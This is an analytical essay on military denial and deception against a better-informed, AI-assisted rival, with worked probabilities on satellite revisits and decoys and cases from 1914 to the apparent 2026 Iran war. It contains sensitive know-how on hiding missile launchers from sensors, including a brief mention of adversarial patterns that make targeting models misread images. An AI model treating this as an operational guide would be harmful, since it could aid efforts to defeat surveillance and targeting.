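# Denial and Deception Against a Rival With Superior Intelligence

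## What denial and deception are, and what a better-informed rival can see

Denial and deception are two ways of keeping a military opponent from the truth. Denial stops the opponent from collecting true information, for instance through camouflage, burial or radio silence. Deception leads the opponent to a false belief, and through that belief to a decision that helps the deceiver. Commanders have practised both since antiquity, very often from the weaker side, and Soviet and Russian officers use a single word, *maskirovka*, for camouflage, concealment, decoys, feints and disinformation. The new development is that some states have a large information advantage, meaning they can observe, interpret and predict their rivals better than those rivals can do the same to them, and AI looks likely to widen it. How much can a state at such a disadvantage still hide or fake?

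The crew of a truck-mounted missile launcher can hide it from overhead cameras by parking under trees, which is called concealment. They can also use camouflage, parking at the edge of the wood and covering the truck with a net that matches the colour and warmth of the foliage. A camera then records the truck, but nobody looking at the picture can tell it from its background. Switching off the radio similarly hides the launcher from an opponent who listens for transmissions. These are all forms of denial, which hides a target's signature, meaning whatever the target gives off or reflects that a sensor can record. A second crew might build a plywood launcher in another wood and light a stove inside it to imitate a warm engine. This is a decoy, a form of deception in which an object is meant to be mistaken for a real target. Unlike an air force that knows it has not found the real launcher,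 one that has bombed the decoy thinks its search is over.

Denial and deception reinforce each other. Elkus (2012), in *The Continuing Relevance of Military Denial and Deception*, explains that denial reduces the channels through which an opponent can learn anything, so the opponent relies more on those that remain, which the deceiver may control. Writers disagree on where to draw the line between the two. Elkus lists camouflage under deception. Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980), in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a study for the CIA, put camouflage and secret-keeping (which they call "cover") at the core of deception, because every deceiver has some truth to protect. However the terms are defined, a deceiver does need to hide that truth, since a decoy will not fool anyone if the real launcher is in plain view beside it.

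Daniel and colleagues also count a deception as successful only if it shapes the opponent's beliefs, then influences the opponent's actions, and finally benefits the deceiver through those actions. They complain that deceptions often get credit for success when only the beliefs have changed.

### Ambiguity and misdirection

A deceiver may try to confuse the opponent or make the opponent sure of something false. Daniel and Herbig call the first kind of deception "ambiguity-increasing", or A-type. Its lies must be plausible and threatening enough that the target cannot ignore them. The target then waits for better information, which gives the deceiver time, or spreads its forces thinly to cover every possibility. Their example is Plan Bodyguard, which the Allies used to protect the 1944 Normandy landings. The planners feigned invasion threats to Scandinavia, western and southern France, Italy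 and the eastern Mediterranean. Some threats were more believable than others, but together they helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them more in France.

"Misleading", or M-type, deception instead reduces ambiguity until the target settles on one wrong answer. In 1941 Germany could not hide the divisions it was massing on the Soviet border, so it passed them off as an exercise connected with the invasion of Britain. It also played on Stalin's expectation that an ultimatum would come before any attack. Soviet intelligence had plenty of evidence of the build-up, but Stalin was wrong about what it was for. This type is the more instructive of the two for a state facing a rival with superb sensors, because a satellite can photograph a division but not its orders.

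Misdirection can gain a deceiver more than ambiguity can, but Daniel and colleagues expect pure misdirection to be rare because prudent commanders seldom stake everything on one forecast. They therefore treat the two types as ends of a scale. They place Fortitude South, the effort to persuade Hitler that the main landing would come at Calais, about three-quarters of the way towards misdirection just before D-Day. A deception that shifts along this scale usually moves towards ambiguity, as the target resists the false answer but is left with more doubt than before. A misdirection that half fails may therefore still help the deceiver. In the woods, placing five plywood launchers in five places would aim to create ambiguity, while adding a busy radio and fresh tyre tracks to a single plywood launcher would aim to misdirect.

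### From sensor to decision

A state searching for a launcher goes through six steps: collection, processing, recognition, fusion, human judgement about whether a launcher is there, and action. The hider can interfere at every step.

Collection is the recording of light, heat, radar echoes and radio signals by satellites, aircraft and listening posts. Forces can hide from these sensors under trees, in tunnels or by keeping radio silence, and can mislead them with decoys, such as a plywood truck with a stove inside to give off heat. A bolder option is to attack the sensors. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that Iran had hit radar systems and satellite communications at US bases in five Gulf countries during its 2026 war with the United States.

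Processing turns the recordings into usable images, tracks and transcripts. Encryption can prevent this step, and a flood of worthless signals can slow it. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how information was hard to get during the Cold War, whereas now it is easy to get but hard to process and make sense of. Delay helps the hider a good deal. If the launcher moves every hour, even a perfect photograph that reaches the analyst after two hours shows a position the launcher has already left.

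At the recognition step, an analyst or a machine-learning model identifies what the sensor recorded. The hider can break up the launcher's outline or paint it with an adversarial pattern, which is computed to make a model misread the image. The hider can also disguise one thing as another. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) describes how, in Vietnam, American F-4 Phantom fighters used electronic disguise to look like slower F-105s on a standard bombing mission. The opposing radar operators received a clear signal but misidentified the aircraft.

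Sensor fusion combines reports from different kinds of sensor into one judgement about what is present. It helps expose cheap fakes. For example, a heat sensor can reveal that a truck that looks real on camera is only plywood, unless a stove inside supplies heat. But fusion can also produce a false conclusion from true reports. The same Naval Institute article describes the German attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège in 1914. General von Emmich had 20,000 men, drawn from five different army corps. Belgian intelligence questioned prisoners and correctly identified their corps, but concluded that all five corps had arrived, some 150,000 men. The Belgians then withdrew the infantry screen.

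People then judge the evidence, and their expectations can mislead them whether or not a deceiver exploits them. Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's attack plan at least a year before 7 October 2023, and months before the attack an analyst reported that a Hamas exercise matched it. CSIS attributes the failure to how people interpreted the evidence. They had anchored on an earlier belief and read the new evidence as confirming it. The last step, action, includes the strike and the check on whether it worked. The launcher can drive off before the missile arrives, or its crew can leave convincing wreckage behind. Elkus says Serbian forces could fool NATO in Kosovo in 1999 partly because it relied on overhead pictures to assess bomb damage.

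Mistakes along this chain are either false positives (reporting a target that is not there) or false negatives (failing to report one that is). Regens and Vandepeer (2023), in *Piercing the Veil of Darkness?*, describe deception as creating both in the adversary's mind. They add that the adversary's intelligence service is both the means of detecting a deception and the channel through which it arrives.

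An invented example shows the trade-off between false negatives and false positives. Suppose a province holds 20 launchers and 2,000 lorries, sheds and tractors of roughly the same size. A model that catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else will report 18 launchers and 100 other objects, so fewer than one report in six is right. Analysts can reduce the false positives by demanding stronger evidence before they report anything, but they will then miss more launchers under good nets, because these give only weak evidence. Denial adds false negatives, and decoys add false positives. Changing the standard of proof reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only better sensors or a better model can reduce both together.

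### What AI adds: Maven in the Iran war

AI has so far changed the middle of the chain most. The leading example is the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir makes for the US military. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used computer vision to sort drone footage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it does now, drawing largely on a March 2026 talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data on one screen, where commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems. It also proposes which unit should strike a target, by what route and with which munitions. In late 2024 the system gained Claude, a language model from Anthropic, a company that the US government has since barred from military work. According to Klare,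 commanders could then call up ranked lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, and after a strike the system could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Some of this evidence comes from named officials. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, as saying that AI had cut work of hours or days to seconds. Lieutenant General Michael Conley of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes. These claims are specific, but they come from users with an interest in the programme. The more vivid details come from press reports. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a *Washington Post* report that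 the system suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates, and a *Guardian* report that it used automated reasoning to weigh the legal grounds for a strike. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted that, as of early March, the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using Claude.

The pace of the bombing is better documented. The war began on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April. The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) repeats that total for 38 days of fighting and adds that 4,000 of the targets were "dynamic", meaning that they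 appeared when aircraft were already in the air. The 4,000 figure is the worrying one for the crew in the wood, because it suggests that the Americans could often run the whole chain within a single flight.

The effect of the strikes is harder to establish. In the same official account, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 80 per cent of Iran's air defence systems were gone, and Secretary Pete Hegseth called the missile programme "functionally destroyed". But a count of targets struck includes any decoys that worked and omits whatever the chain never found. The 80 per cent figure has the same weakness, because it depends on intelligence about how many systems Iran had to begin with. Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April, yet O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, found that it was still striking US forces and oil tankers in late November.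 By July, according to sources O'Connor cites by way of Axios, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Many false negatives could explain why Iran kept shooting as the list ran out, but so could rebuilding, and the public evidence does not settle which.

At least one strike was based on a false positive. On the first day a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed, by differing counts, between 156 and more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding by Central Command that US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials told the *New York Times* that the likely cause was human error, not new technology; other reports that O'Connor cites also blame over-reliance on AI. Nobody in Iran had tried to deceive the US, but an out-of-date record still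 passed every check in the chain. Defense One (2026) warned that the push for speed threatens to overwhelm planners' ability to validate their data, and a deceiver who planted a false record would be relying on that weakness.

### Why weaker states turn to these methods, and Clausewitz's doubt

Money is the plainest reason for small and medium powers to disrupt a rival's network of sensors and weapons instead of trying to build their own, as *Hider-Finder Competition, Deception, and Ground Manoeuvre on the “Transparent Battlefield”* advises. The French army reportedly bought 3,000 nets that hide equipment from radar and infrared sensors for about $21.6 million, or $7,200 a net. A Ukrainian company makes decoy howitzers for around $1,000 each. Denmark, by contrast, announced some $21 billion of defence investment in 2023, and a year later its forces had trouble paying their daily expenses.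 The article borrows an idea from naval strategy, where a fleet too weak to control a stretch of sea may still deny its use to others. The article acknowledges that its advice is limited to forces with a mainly defensive purpose.

An old objection to deception comes from *On War*, the early nineteenth-century treatise by the Prussian general Clausewitz. He grants that false reports and sham orders take little effort, but finds that they usually achieve little too. To make a real impression on the enemy, a general must go through the motions of preparing a battle. This takes time and troops, and a greater impression takes more of both. If the trick fails, those troops are missing at the decisive point. Clausewitz concludes that a general needs insight more than cunning.

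Clausewitz's objection that deception diverts forces from the fighting looks weak when the decoy is a $1,000 plywood howitzer, since building one doesn't require taking a division from the front. The objection is much stronger against a rival that can quickly combine several types of sensor, because, as the *Hider-Finder* article concedes, fooling only one type then does little. The decoy now also needs heat, a radar echo and perhaps a radio operator, which fits Clausewitz's rule that making a greater impression takes more resources. Denial has similar drawbacks. A launcher that spends the day under a net with its radio off is safe, but it is not firing, and a state that hides its strength may find it harder to use that strength in bargaining.

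The historical record does not settle how well deception works. Daniel and colleagues conclude that deceptions almost always bring some advantage to those who try them. But they draw heavily on the Second World War, and they acknowledge that one can seldom tell how much a deception influenced the enemy's decision. Elkus, by contrast, thinks that failures far outnumber the famous successes and that deception can only amplify the effect of real forces.

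Clausewitz makes an exception for the weak. The smaller a commander's forces, he writes, the better stratagem suits them, and for the very weak it is the last resource left. His objection to ruses assumes that the troops sent on them could have won something elsewhere. A state whose launchers would not survive an hour in the open gives up much less by keeping them in the wood.

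## Hiding forces from satellites, aircraft and signal intercepts

A launcher in a wood may be hidden from one sensor and obvious to another. A camouflage net can hide it from a camera but not mask its radio signals, and even with the radio off, the heat of its engine can still reveal it. Satellites and aircraft carry four main kinds of sensor, and avoiding each one imposes a different burden on the crew.

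### What each sensor measures, and what it costs to avoid

An optical camera records the sunlight that objects reflect, so it needs daylight and a fairly clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that satellites have both for about 30 per cent of all hours over land. Using hourly weather data for 2021 from four American submarine and bomber bases, they found only 64 hours in the year when a satellite could have photographed all four at once. Night and cloud can therefore hide a launcher without camouflage, but the crew then has to move when conditions allow, not when the commander wants. In clear daylight, the launcher needs trees, a roof or a net to cover it, or a vehicle that looks ordinary. In the 1980s, Soviet engineers worked on an intercontinental missile that would travel in what looked like a common articulated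 lorry. Fetter and Sankaran think that analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads, even in the sharpest satellite pictures. To fit the disguise, the missile could weigh no more than a normal load.

Infrared sensors can detect a warm engine at night. The crew can cover it with a heat-blocking net or let it go cold, but a cold engine makes the launcher slower to leave. No method reliably hides a launch from satellites, which detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile as it climbs. Even very small satellites with uncooled cameras have now done this. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that in Iran the satellites then relay the coordinates to drones, aircraft and missile units, while the crew hurries to pack up and hide a vehicle that can be 20 metres long.

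Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud and rain. An antenna small enough for a satellite would normally give a very blurred picture from orbit, so the radar combines echoes from many points along its path, as if one enormous antenna had received them all. It can cover a wide area coarsely or hold its beam on one spot for a sharp image, so it is better at checking a suspected hiding place than at finding one.

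A related radar mode picks out moving vehicles, because the echo from a moving truck comes back at a slightly different frequency from the echo of the ground. This is hard to do from orbit, where the satellite's own speed shifts every echo far more than the truck does, but Canada's RADARSAT-2 has detected cars travelling at only 8 kilometres an hour. The crew can cover the truck in material that absorbs the pulses. They can also jam the radar, but a jammer is a powerful transmitter that anyone listening can detect. Stopping the truck defeats the moving-target mode but delays the launcher's arrival at its firing site.

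Several satellites that pick up the same transmission can locate its source by triangulation. To make this harder, forces can shorten their messages to bursts, hop between frequencies, or use lasers and land lines instead of radio. However, land lines only reach places where somebody has laid a cable, and a crew that keeps silent altogether has to carry standing orders because it cannot report a change of plan. Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for the think tank CEPA, infers that Iran came to depend on small units working from standing orders in 2026, and notes that its salvoes were smaller, less regular and less coordinated than in 2025. Strikes on Iran's command posts probably contributed more to this than radio discipline did, but any force that stops communicating can expect a similar loss of coordination.

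Putting forces underground is the only measure that works against all four kinds of sensor, because rock blocks light, heat, radar and radio. But most launchers have to come back out through a door to fire.

### How often a satellite comes back

Most satellites cannot watch a place continuously, and the interval between passes is called the revisit time. Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes in the open to set up, fire and get back under cover, and starts at a random moment between evenly spaced passes. If the exposure is shorter than the revisit time, the chance that a satellite passes overhead during it is the exposed time divided by the revisit time. Otherwise, a pass is certain. The chance is one in twelve with a pass every four hours, and five in six with a pass every 24 minutes. The difference grows quickly with repeated launches. With four-hourly passes, a crew that fires ten times has about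 a 42 per cent chance of never being exposed during a pass, whereas with 24-minute passes the chance is only one in 36 after two launches.

According to The Irish Times, an Iranian crew can launch in as little as 10 minutes from a site it has prepared and practised on, but launching from a roadside or field can add up to 30 minutes because the soldiers must steady the truck and redo their calculations. With a pass overhead every 24 minutes, the chance of exposure is 42 per cent for a 10-minute launch and 100 per cent for a 40-minute one.

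Orbits are predictable, so real crews don't have to start at random. If a satellite passes every four hours, a crew with the timetable can drive out just after one pass and be back under cover more than three and a half hours before the next. If one passes every 24 minutes, the crew must start within four minutes of the last pass or wait. If the satellites carry only optical cameras, the crew can also wait for night. Radar works in the dark, so the spread of radar satellites matters more to the crew than the spread of cameras.

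A force that has been photographed can also escape attack by moving before a strike arrives. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* notes that an Iraqi launcher in 1991 could get five miles from its firing point in ten minutes, which left a pilot with 78 square miles to search. The area grows with the square of the delay, so after 20 minutes at the same speed it would be 314 square miles.

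### Cheap satellites and the closing gaps

Revisit times have fallen because satellites have become cheap. Fetter and Sankaran compare the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s with the SkySats of the American company Planet. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 metres. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. Launch prices have also dropped, from about $65,000 a kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy.

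At the end of 2024 Planet's 21 SkySats could visit a given place six times a day on average, which is the four-hour case above. The company plans to raise this to up to 30 visits a day, or one every 48 minutes. The 20-minute launch would then coincide with a pass 42 per cent of the time. Cutting the interval to 24 minutes would require twice as many visits. Planet's 150 or so shoebox-sized Doves already photograph the whole Earth every day, but at a resolution of 4 metres, so a 20-metre launcher appears as a smudge five pixels long.

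The price of radar satellites appears to have fallen even more sharply, though the comparison is partly misleading. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and a similar sum to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area only 20–40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for $5–10 million each.

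But each of these small satellites surveys only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as a large one, which would have cost roughly $1 billion to add. Searching as much ground as one large satellite therefore takes about a hundred small ones, which together cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so the saving is modest at best. The saving is very large for watching a place already known to the searcher, because the hundred can pass over it far more often. So cheap radar satellites are a much greater danger to a launcher near a known tunnel mouth than to one parked at an unknown spot in a country the size of Iran.

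Weaker states can also use these satellites. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* reports that Iran, which has only one high-resolution imaging satellite, targeted American bases in 2026 using commercial images, some bought through China, and probably had Russian help. The stronger side also has to hide its forces. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats it as an open question whether American mobile launchers can survive under Chinese surveillance.

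### India's nuclear tests, 1998

In 1998 India hid preparations for nuclear tests at a fixed site, Pokhran in the Rajasthan desert, from American satellites. The satellites had photographed test preparations there in 1995, and Washington had pressed the Indian government to call off the test. Indian engineers learned from this roughly what had given them away. In 1998 they did much of the work at night, returned vehicles and equipment to their usual places before morning, and dressed the scientists as soldiers. India announced five nuclear explosions on 11 and 13 May, and the CIA learned of the first three from the prime minister's statement.

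Working at night and knowing the satellites' timetable explain part of this success. But according to press accounts at the time, satellites had photographed signs of activity at the site shortly before the first explosions, and nobody raised the alarm in time. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, faulted analysts for assuming that the new government would not really test. He also found that the agencies could collect more pictures than their staff could examine.

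### The hunt for Iraq's Scuds, 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. It had both fixed launch sites and trucks that could carry and fire the missiles. According to the blogger secretaryrofdefenserock in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, coalition aircraft destroyed or neutralised 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq within days, and the Iraqis never tried to launch from them. The trucks were much harder to find. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* quotes the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's postwar study, which counted 88 Scud launches in all and called the effort to suppress the mobile launchers the "most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect of the air campaign".

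Allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*, or about 28 for every missile Iraq fired. American commanders announced during the war that they had knocked out 16 mobile launchers. After the war, UN inspectors in Iraq found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed even one, and many of the supposed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or similar vehicles. Air attacks may still have destroyed some. Time reported that the inspectors had supervised the destruction of some launchers and had only Iraq's word that it had scrapped the rest, though they had no evidence against the claim. The Pentagon conceded that the damage was less than it had thought.

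The launchers survived, but the hunt reduced their rate of fire. According to a Department of Defense account (1996), Iraq fired an average of five Scuds a day in the first ten days and one a day over the remaining 33, a drop of about four-fifths. Crews fire less often when they must hide between launches and move immediately after each one.

### Iran's tunnels and launchers, 2025 and 2026

CEPA's article calls Israel's 12-day air campaign against Iran in June 2025 arguably the first to hit mobile launchers on a large scale. The main change since 1991 was the use of armed drones. According to FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, Israel kept them constantly over the relevant parts of Iran, where they found and struck numerous launchers, some just before they fired. Crews under a drone had no gap in surveillance to exploit. The drones could stay only because Israel had first broken Iran's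 air defences, so a hider's anti-aircraft missiles do as much for concealment as its nets. CEPA also gives much of the credit to intelligence gathered before the war about storage bases and the routes out of them.

Iran's main protection was its "missile cities", networks of tunnels deep under mountains. A crew can spend the hour or more needed to load a missile and enter its navigation and weather data inside the tunnels, then spend as little as 10 minutes outside. But an enemy generally knows where the tunnels are, and in 2026 drones waited above the entrances and caught launchers as they came out. The Irish Times reports signs that Israel and the United States collapsed some entrances to force crews to use the few that remained.

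Iran also spread launchers around the countryside, in barns and thickets and under bridges. The Jerusalem Post describes a site among waterworks that stayed quiet for most of three weeks before a missile team emerged and fired. But lorries must keep bringing dispersed launchers new missiles, and an enemy who follows the lorries may find the launchers.

Estimates of how many Iranian launchers survived the 2025 war differ. The Israeli military estimated that it had destroyed about 250, or roughly two-thirds of the total, and that around 100 remained, according to The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*. But L'Orient Today's *Israeli army releases assessment of its 'achievements' in war with Iran* reported that the army's published summary claimed just under half had been destroyed. When the next war began eight months later, Israel put Iran's total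 at about 470. If only 100 had been left, Iran must have built or repaired some 370 in that time. This is possible because Iran builds its launchers on commercial trucks, which are cheap to replace and easy to hide in civilian traffic, as Atashjameh (2025) notes in *Ballistic Missile Launchers*. But it is at least as likely that Israel overcounted the launchers it destroyed in 2025.

The 2026 figures conflict more sharply. The Express Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 13 March that Israel estimated about two-thirds of Iran's launchers had been destroyed, up only slightly from 60 per cent a week earlier despite heavy bombing in between. Later that month one senior Israeli source put the figure at 75 per cent and another at 60. In early April Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*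 that the American estimate was about half still intact, while Israeli officials put the operational share at 20–25 per cent.

Much of the gap comes from launchers trapped behind collapsed entrances, which the Israeli count of surviving launchers left out and the American one may have included. This is Beirut's *Operation Roaring Lion's Impact* breaks down Israel's 60 per cent into about 200 launchers destroyed and 80 put out of action by strikes on underground storage, such as tunnel entrances. If those 80 are counted as surviving, 57 per cent of the 470 launchers remain, which is close to the American estimate.

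Iran's recovery of buried launchers soon after the April ceasefire showed that they should be counted as surviving. *For Iran, Flexing Control Over Waterway Is New Deterrent* (Mazzetti, Entous and Barnes, 2026) reported that Iran had recovered about 100 of them, which raised the share of its launchers it could use from half to more than 60 per cent. *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that by May, American agencies believed Iran still fielded about 70 per cent of its launchers and had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities. The White House rejected this account.

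Iran's tunnels failed to keep its missile sites secret, but they made the sites hard to destroy. The Pentagon was short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea, so in many cases it sealed the entrances and left the contents intact. Given time, Iran could reopen those sites with bulldozers.

If Israel destroyed 200 of 470 launchers outright, Iran could not have had 70 per cent of that number in May unless it had built new ones. Either it did, or some of the targets counted as launchers were something else, perhaps decoys or, as in 1991, ordinary trucks, or the two countries started from different totals. There is too little public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

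The drop in Iranian fire also does not show whether the launchers were destroyed. The US said that launches fell by almost 90 per cent in the first four days of the 2026 war, and missiles aimed at the United Arab Emirates fell from as many as 165 on the first day to seven on the following Thursday. Launches could have fallen this way because the launchers were destroyed or because their crews were waiting underground. Even in November, US officials could estimate only with low confidence that Iran had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such counts can be very uncertain even with all the classified information.

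### Too few images or too few analysts

Two shortages have protected hidden forces: a searcher may have no image of the launcher, or may have one that nobody has looked at. People who expect AI to end concealment tend to confuse the two. Iran covers about 1.6 million square kilometres. At ten seconds per square kilometre, checking a single day's images of the whole country would keep more than 550 analysts busy for eight hours. A recognition model can do that work in a fraction of the time and repeat it every day. Fetter and Sankaran accept that machine learning may take over this job if the model can handle odd viewing angles and opponents who are trying to fool it.

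Image-recognition models cannot find a launcher that no sensor has photographed. In the worked example with a pass every four hours, eleven out of twelve launches leave no image of the crew at work, so even a perfect analyst with unlimited time would miss them. Adding satellites and drones or destroying air defences can reduce that number, but analysing the images faster cannot.

At Pokhran the Americans had pictures but too few people reading them with an open mind, so a model that flagged any change at the site every morning might well have given Washington its warning. In Iraq, by contrast, pilots mostly had only a launch flash and a growing circle of desert to search. In 2026 the Americans had the Maven system to sort their imagery, but about half of Iran's launchers were still intact after five weeks of bombing. Britzky and colleagues' sources gave the tunnels as a primary reason, along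 with the crews' success at firing and moving on, and did not list a shortage of analysts.

AI can still ease the shortage of images by choosing where the sensors should look. For example, a program that tracked every supply lorry leaving a known missile base for a month might identify the few that kept stopping at the same barn, and a single drone could then watch it. The searcher would need no extra satellites, but it would need a month of pictures of the lorries. The missile crew could prevent the searcher from getting those pictures by moving the missiles at night, under cloud, or before the war began.

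## Decoys and the cost of checking false targets

More pictures help a searcher find launchers, but decoys can still defeat it, because every fake that passes for a launcher requires either a missile or closer inspection. The American naval officer Keating, in *Hedge with Non-Kinetic Defense*, recommends inflatable aircraft for US airfields in the Pacific because they would force this choice on China. Chinese missile units could fire at everything that looks like a tanker or a bomber and deplete their missile stocks, or they could use time and satellites to work out which aircraft are real while the Americans move.

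A decoy is useful because it draws fire or uses up the searcher's time. It also wears down the searcher's confidence. A commander who has bombed three plywood trucks will hesitate to act on a fourth report, even if the fourth truck is real.

A false signal can also expose the searcher. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls a night in January 2025 at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk, when nobody knew which side held a certain trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin pretended on the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check, along with an unarmed third person who was apparently their prisoner. With one radio call, the Ukrainians had learned who held the trench. Maurin has since founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, and so has a commercial interest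 in the case for them.

### How likely a report is to be real

Suppose a province holds 20 launchers and 80 decoys. A sensor and its recognition model report 90 per cent of the launchers, but they also accept 30 per cent of the decoys as real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a reported object is a launcher. It divides the share of objects that are launchers and get reported by the share of all objects that get reported:

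P(launcher | report) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Counted as objects, that is 18 launchers and 24 decoys, or 42 reports, of which 43 per cent are true.

The result depends heavily on the share of decoys the model accepts as real. If a better model accepts only 5 per cent, it reports 4 decoys, and 82 per cent of its reports are true. If the other side then builds better decoys and raises the share to 60 per cent, the model reports 48 decoys, and only 27 per cent of its reports are true. The last column of the table applies to an attacker that has 20 missiles, picks among the reports at random and destroys whatever it aims at.

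| Decoys accepted as real | Reports | Share of reports that are true | Launchers destroyed by 20 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42 | 43% | about 9 |
| 5% | 22 | 82% | about 16 |
| 60% | 66 | 27% | about 5 |

Without decoys, the same 20 missiles would have been enough for all 18 reported launchers. But an attacker with 66 missiles could hit every object reported in any of the three cases and destroy all 18 launchers each time, so decoys save launchers only when the attacker is short of missiles or some other resource.

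The attacker is often short of time. If a drone needs half an hour to inspect each reported object, 42 reports take 21 hours of flying, including 12 hours inspecting decoys. With the better decoys, the inspections take 33 hours. An Iranian crew that needs between 10 and 40 minutes in the open will usually have left before the drone arrives.

The hider can make up for a rival's better model by adding decoys. But once the acceptance rate for decoys has fallen from 30 to 5 per cent, the hider needs 480 of them instead of 80 to bring the share of true reports back down to 43 per cent.

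### Adding the prices

Suppose each missile costs $1 million and each decoy costs $10,000, enough for a plywood launcher with a heater and a radar reflector. The 80 decoys then cost $800,000. An attacker who fires at every report wastes 24 missiles on them, worth $24 million, so the cost-exchange ratio is 30 to 1 in the hider's favour. With the better model, the attacker wastes only four missiles and the ratio falls to 5 to 1. If decoys good enough to be accepted 60 per cent of the time cost $50,000 each, the hider pays $4 million and the attacker wastes $48 million, a ratio of 12 to 1. These decoys waste twice as many missiles as the original ones, but they waste less of the attacker's money per dollar the hider spends.

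On average, each decoy costs such an attacker the price of a missile multiplied by the chance that the model accepts the decoy. If that chance is 30 per cent and a missile costs $1 million, a decoy is worth building if it costs less than $300,000. At 5 per cent, the limit is $50,000. The price of the weapon matters just as much. If the attacker uses $20,000 drones instead of missiles, the 24 wasted shots cost $480,000, which is less than the hider spent on decoys.

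A rich attacker may tolerate a bad ratio as long as its stocks last, so Keating's argument is about stocks. In a Naval War College wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Keating commanded the American side, which distorted its ships' radar images and pulled its tankers and bombers out of range. The American side still lost cruisers and destroyers, but the Chinese side used up more than a quarter of its missiles in a few days, and Keating says the number it had to fire at each ship rose almost tenfold. A wargame's results depend on how effective its designers assume such measures to be, so this one illustrates how they can drain an attacker's stocks better than it measures how much they would.

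### Kosovo, 1999

In 1999 NATO aircraft spent 78 days bombing Yugoslavia, whose forces were driving Albanians out of Kosovo. Just Security lists Serbian decoys among the reasons that NATO's early count of destroyed tanks was too high. Counts from different sources vary enormously. *Disjointed War*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, compares the Pentagon, NATO and *Newsweek* counts with Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* adds the Serbian claim.

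| Who counted | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Serbian claim | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| Fall in Yugoslavia's declared holdings, 1999 to 2000 | 9 | 20 | 15 |

The rows do not all measure the same thing. The Pentagon's chart did not show whether its 120 tanks (including self-propelled guns) were destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. NATO's later figure counts "successful strikes", meaning that at least two sources agreed a weapon had hit what looked like a valid target. A pilot's report and the video from the same cockpit could count as two sources, though a good decoy would look real in both.

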